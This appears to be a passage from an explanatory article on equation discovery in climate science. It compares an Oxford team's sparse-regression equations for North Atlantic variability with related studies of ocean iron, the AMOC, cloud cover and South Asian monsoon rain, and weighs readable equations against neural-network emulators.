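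The team could fairly easily add outside influences. Supplying greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanic dust as known inputs, with one term for each in every equation, would increase the number of candidate terms from 30 to 39. Estimating their effects would be harder, because greenhouse gases rose throughout the training period and aerosol pollution around the Atlantic rose and fell only once. A regression could easily fail to separate the effect of either one from part of a slow natural swing.

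It is less clear whether the links themselves are changing. In *Forced reorganisation of the North Atlantic SST–NAO relationship*, Colfescu (2026) used 40 simulations with one climate model to study how sea temperature and the winter NAO are related as emissions rise. Colfescu averaged the simulations to separate changes caused by outside influences from natural variations. In the simulations, the link between the natural variations stays broadly stable through the century, while the link between the externally driven changes weakens and eventually reverses. If this is right, equations for natural variations might remain useful, but they would miss the externally driven part of the relationship.

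A referee's review of Colfescu's manuscript recommended major revision, partly because the study gave no margin of error for the reversal. Averaging 40 simulations doesn't remove all the natural variation. According to the review, outside influences account for only about 3% of the NAO's variance in the study. The natural variation left in the average would by itself produce about 2.4%, so most of the apparent signal could be noise. The correlation between predicted and simulated NAO values also changed little, from 0.19 in the historical period to about 0.16 late in the century.

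Links can also vary within the period that the Oxford team used for fitting. *Think Twice Before Using NAO Time Series in Your Next Climate Study* (Lee, 2026) describes work by Enders and colleagues on satellite records of the Gulf Stream from 1993 to 2023. A positive NAO usually shifts the current north, and the link is strongest after about eight months, but the relationship reversed between 2004 and 2008. The centres of high and low pressure had moved south and west, so the same NAO value came with a different wind pattern. An ocean model driven only by wind reproduced the reversal, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the period lasted little more than four years.

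The Oxford team measured the NAO in two fixed boxes, so its index can't show when the pressure centres move. The −1.75N term in the AMV equation may therefore average over periods in which the same NAO value had different effects on the ocean. The cross terms let the effect of one index depend on the value of another, but they can't represent a change unrelated to the three indices. The team could check for such changes by fitting the equations separately to the first and second halves of the record, although each half would contain fewer than two 20-year cycles.

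## What else has equation discovery found about the climate?

Huntingford, Nicoll and two colleagues made a general case for equation discovery in March 2025, almost nine months before the Oxford team submitted its North Atlantic study. Climate models have to describe a world with more greenhouse gas than modern records cover. Most AI programs are emulators, which learn to copy data and may fail outside its range. An equation can fail there too, but a scientist can first examine its terms and judge whether they still hold. Climate models are also built from equations, so a modeller can replace a poor equation with a discovered one.

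### Three proposed uses

Huntingford and colleagues first suggest using the method for storms. Climate models typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 200 kilometres wide, which are too large to represent individual storms. Modellers therefore estimate the combined effect of each cell's storms with approximate formulas called parameterizations, which often produce rain that is too light and too frequent. Models with cells less than 10 kilometres wide do better, but they need so much computing power that researchers mostly run them for limited regions and periods. Huntingford and colleagues propose treating these fine simulations as observations and searching them for equations that work at the coarse scale. The equations would also have to conserve moisture and energy, which ordinary regression doesn't guarantee.

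Huntingford and colleagues' second proposal is to apply equation discovery to the land carbon cycle. The land and the ocean absorb a substantial part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but researchers don't know the split between them to within a billion tonnes of carbon a year. The equations for photosynthesis are well established, but their parameters may apply only to a single field, while a model cell can contain several kinds of vegetation. The team would fit equations to readings from towers that measure the carbon dioxide passing between land and air, then use satellite images to extend them to whole cells. This would mainly improve the parameters in known equations.

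The third use is building simplified ocean models to study tipping points, where a little extra warming causes a large change. Full climate models give different estimates of how much greenhouse gas would trigger such changes, and they are too slow to run for every possible future. A few equations fitted to each model's output would run quickly, and the differences between the fitted numbers could help explain why the estimates differ.

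The North Atlantic study is closest to this third use, although the team fitted its equations to a reanalysis. Huntingford and colleagues had expected sparse regression to need only "a limited time series" and to work well with noisy data. The problems with 876 months of Atlantic data suggest that their expectations were optimistic. Huntingford and colleagues also described a version of SINDy that accepts outside inputs such as greenhouse gas levels, but the Oxford team didn't use that version.

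### Does the method recover known laws?

Researchers can test equation discovery on a simulation whose equations they already know. Wang and colleagues did this in 2026 with colloidal iron, microscopic iron particles suspended in seawater. They applied symbolic regression to a fairly sparse set of samples from an ocean model to look for the equations that governed the iron. Symbolic regression found six equations that reproduced the large-scale patterns as well as the model's own equations did, according to *Machine Learning Rediscovers Equations Governing Ocean Biogeochemistry*, an article in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine.

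The word "rediscovers" in the headline is misleading, because the six equations are different from the original ones and simpler. If different equations can produce equally good patterns, a realistic spectrum or a 20-year peak can't show that the Oxford study's North Atlantic equations are the right ones. The iron equations also leave out salinity, probably because it varies little across the ocean. An equation can therefore omit a variable that hardly changed in the data but might matter if it changed more.

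Wu, Jochum and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Guided Derivation of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) Strength*, looked for an equation for the AMOC, which the Oxford model lacks. They used four 8,000-year simulations of an ice-age climate. The simulations contained 13 Dansgaard–Oeschger events, in which Greenland warmed abruptly and the AMOC strengthened. The starts and ends of these events gave the researchers 26 sudden changes to study.

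They first trained neural networks to predict the AMOC's strength 20 years ahead from the previous 50 years of several variables. Then they shuffled one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the NAO made little difference. The flow of fresh water into the sea surface mattered most, followed by the density of the water at a depth of 200 metres. Symbolic regression on the most useful variables, followed by some simplification, gave an equation of this form:

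$$\text{AMOC}(t) \approx c_1 + c_2F + c_3\frac{F}{\rho}$$

F is the surface freshwater flow 20 years earlier, which the climate model records as an equivalent flow of salt, and ρ (rho) is the density at 200 metres at the same date. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ come from the fit.

The printed value of c₃ is probably missing a factor of a thousand. With density in grams per cubic centimetre, the unit the paper gives, the last term is only about a thousandth of the size of the middle one, so density would have almost no effect, contrary to the paper's own findings. The equation is short enough that a reader can find this error with a calculator. With the factor restored, the two terms nearly cancel, and a 0.1% rise in density from a typical value of 1.027 reduces the effect of the freshwater flow by about 9%, which makes the equation harder to interpret than it looks.

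Wu and colleagues compared their result with a scaling law from 1987, in which the AMOC's strength is proportional to the cube root of the density difference between the tropics and the far North Atlantic. Under that law, doubling the difference strengthens the AMOC by 26%. The two formulas behaved very similarly, scoring 0.996 where 1 is a perfect match. But the new equation has no cube root and depends directly on fresh water, so the program reproduced the law's behaviour with a different formula. The equation also missed the AMOC's extremes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the process is "full of subjective choices", as it was in the Oxford study.

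Their result supports the general idea that fresh water can control the AMOC, which the Oxford team's freshwater mechanism depends on. However, the ice-age events involved extensive sea ice and shifts of the whole circulation, so they provide little evidence about whether a few rainy years over today's Labrador Sea would have a noticeable effect.

### New equations for clouds and monsoon rain

Ocean modellers were already using equation discovery to look for new parameterizations in 2020. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes how Zanna and Bolton applied sparse regression to 1,000 snapshots from a high-resolution ocean simulation to find a formula for the effect of eddies on larger currents. They compared this formula with a neural network and with a formula researchers had derived by hand.

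Cloud researchers have gone further and put a discovered equation into a working climate model. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) added an equation for the fraction of a grid cell that clouds cover to ICON-A, the atmospheric part of a global climate model. They had found the equation earlier by symbolic regression on simulations detailed enough to represent storms.

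At first, the amounts of sunlight and heat leaving the simulated Earth were far from the observed values. The researchers used an optimization program to adjust 24 of the model's parameters, starting with two-day runs and working up to year-long ones. They also tuned the original ICON-A automatically, to separate the benefit of the equation from that of the tuning. In a simulation of 1979 to 1999, the typical error in cloud cover with the new equation was 15% lower worldwide and 76% lower over the Southern Ocean. The new equation also added cloud over Canada and Greenland, where the model already had too much.

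Grundner and colleagues also raised the sea surface temperature by 4°C everywhere. Cloud tops rose and low cloud decreased over much of the world, as other models and observations suggest they should. The experiment resembles the uniform-warming test in which emulators trained on ERA5 gave mostly unreliable results. However, the equation had a somewhat easier task than the emulators, because it supplied only the cloud cover and the rest of the model used established physics.

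Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) directly compared equations with neural networks for the South Asian monsoon in *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*. They used ERA5 data for June to August from 2000 to 2020. They had about ten million samples, each covering three hours at one grid point, and kept the last three years for testing.

Monsoon rain depends on heat and moisture at many heights, which would give a symbolic regression too many variables to search. Ferretti and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn how much weight each height deserved, which reduced each vertical profile to a single number. PySR, an evolutionary search program, then looked for equations that used these numbers. The simplest of the resulting equations has this form:

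$$P = e^{\lambda \max(M,\,I)^3} - 1$$

P is the rain in three hours, M measures the moisture of the lower atmosphere, and I measures its instability, or how readily air near the surface will rise. The constant λ sets how quickly rain increases, and the equation predicts no rain when M and I are both negative. Only the larger of M and I affects the prediction, so if M is 2 and I is 1, raising I to 1.5 does not change the predicted rain.

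A standard measure of buoyancy adds moisture and instability instead of taking their maximum. The new form appeared in all three of the team's searches, which began from different random starting points. It explained 32% of the variance in the test years. When the researchers replaced the maximum with two kinds of sum, the equation explained 27% or 31%, so the advantage over the better sum is small. The equation also underestimates the heaviest rain, which in ERA5 tends to fall when M and I are both large.

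Including heat from the surface improved the predictions, but the neural networks still did better:

| Model | Share of rainfall variance explained in the test years |
|---|---|
| Equation using the standard buoyancy measure | 0.28 |
| Equation using moisture and instability | 0.32 |
| Best equation, which adds surface heating | 0.42 |
| Neural network using the condensed profiles and surface data | 0.50 |
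| Neural network using the full profiles and surface data | 0.58 |

The networks have about 45,000 to 53,000 adjustable numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as the best equation. Because the equation is so short, the researchers could find and correct a physical error in it. In 11% of the test samples, an early version predicted less rain when the air near the surface had more energy, although more energy should favour storms. They traced the error to a factor that changed sign over land, and altered that factor so that the error could never occur. The corrected equation predicted rain just as well.

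The surface terms helped over the ocean but hardly at all over land. Ferretti and colleagues also warn that their equations describe rain as ERA5 represents it and relate conditions at the same moment without establishing causes. Both warnings also apply to the rainfall terms in the Oxford model.

### How does the Oxford study compare?

| Study | Source of the data | New or known equation? |
|---|---|---|
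| Nicoll and colleagues (North Atlantic) | Reanalysis | New |
| Wang and colleagues (iron) | Ocean model | Known, but the program found different, simpler equations |
| Wu and colleagues (AMOC) | Climate model | New form that behaves like a 1987 law |
| Grundner and colleagues (clouds) | Storm-resolving simulations | New |
| Ferretti and colleagues (monsoon) | Reanalysis | New, with an instability term like the one in an older measure |

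Most of these researchers took their data from simulations, which can supply far more examples than the historical record. But the program may also learn the simulation's mistakes. Grundner and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning and checking their model against real observations.

The monsoon study shows that a reanalysis can also supply millions of samples when the process takes hours and occurs in many places. Nicoll and colleagues couldn't get that many because they were studying swings that last decades in a single ocean basin. They could, however, apply their method to 73-year sections of a long climate simulation and see how often it gives the same equations. If the equations varied widely between sections, those from the real record would deserve less confidence.

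None of these programs exactly recovered an established climate law. The cloud equation has passed the most practical test by improving a working climate model. The Oxford equations are at an earlier stage. Forecasters would probably use them on their own rather than inside a climate model, because they describe a whole ocean basin and couldn't replace a formula for a single grid cell.

### Readable equations or better predictions?

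Ferretti and colleagues' best equation has a little over 70% of the skill of their best neural network. How much skill is worth giving up for a readable equation depends on what the prediction is for. Tapio Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, argues that people can trust a black-box weather program because they can check its forecasts every day. Engineers can't check a climate projection this way, because they have to build storm drains now for rain that may not fall for decades.

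Schneider argues that in such cases trust has to come from a chain of reasoning that others can audit, from the assumptions to the predicted outcome. Each link should have known limits and be testable separately, so a readable equation is not enough. The cloud formula is one link in a larger physical model, and researchers can test it separately against cloud observations. In the Oxford model, a term such as −2.07NP is easy to read, but it combines several possible processes, and nobody has yet tested any of them separately.

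Ten-year forecasts fall between weather forecasts and long-term projections. Researchers can eventually check them, but a forecaster who started now would have only two complete, non-overlapping results by 2050. Hindcasts provide a few more. With so few checks, a forecaster has good reason to prefer a model with a clear physical explanation, even if a neural network scores somewhat higher.

Some discovered equations are also emulators. Le Roux, Tandeo and colleagues (2026), in *Equation discovery for climate impact*, use symbolic regression to emulate models of climate impacts under scenarios those models haven't been run on. Their equations are readable, but are meant to reproduce another model's output. They still have to be tested in new scenarios, which researchers can do directly by running the original model. Gavin gives this as a reason for the success of emulators in climate research.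 Researchers can't test the Oxford equations this way, because nobody can rerun the real Atlantic.

Neural networks that forecast the weather now match physical models and sometimes beat them on short-range measures. Gavin doesn't oppose neural networks, but he points out that emulators don't yet respond to carbon dioxide as a climate model does, and don't explain why anything changes. Training them on simulations with sudden, almost random changes in sea temperature might improve their responses, because it would make them less dependent on present conditions persisting.

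Climate models with neural networks have also progressed more slowly than Gavin expected. The networks are hard to connect to older models because they are usually written in Python and the models in Fortran. The learned parts also sometimes become unstable or give nonsense. A short formula avoids the first problem, because a programmer can write it directly into the old code. This advantage may not last. In August 2026, Koldunov and colleagues reported that AI agents had quickly translated a complete ocean model into JAX, a Python system widely used for machine learning, without compromising its physics. If other models are translated too, neural networks will be easier to add, and the case for equations will depend more on whether scientists can understand and test them.
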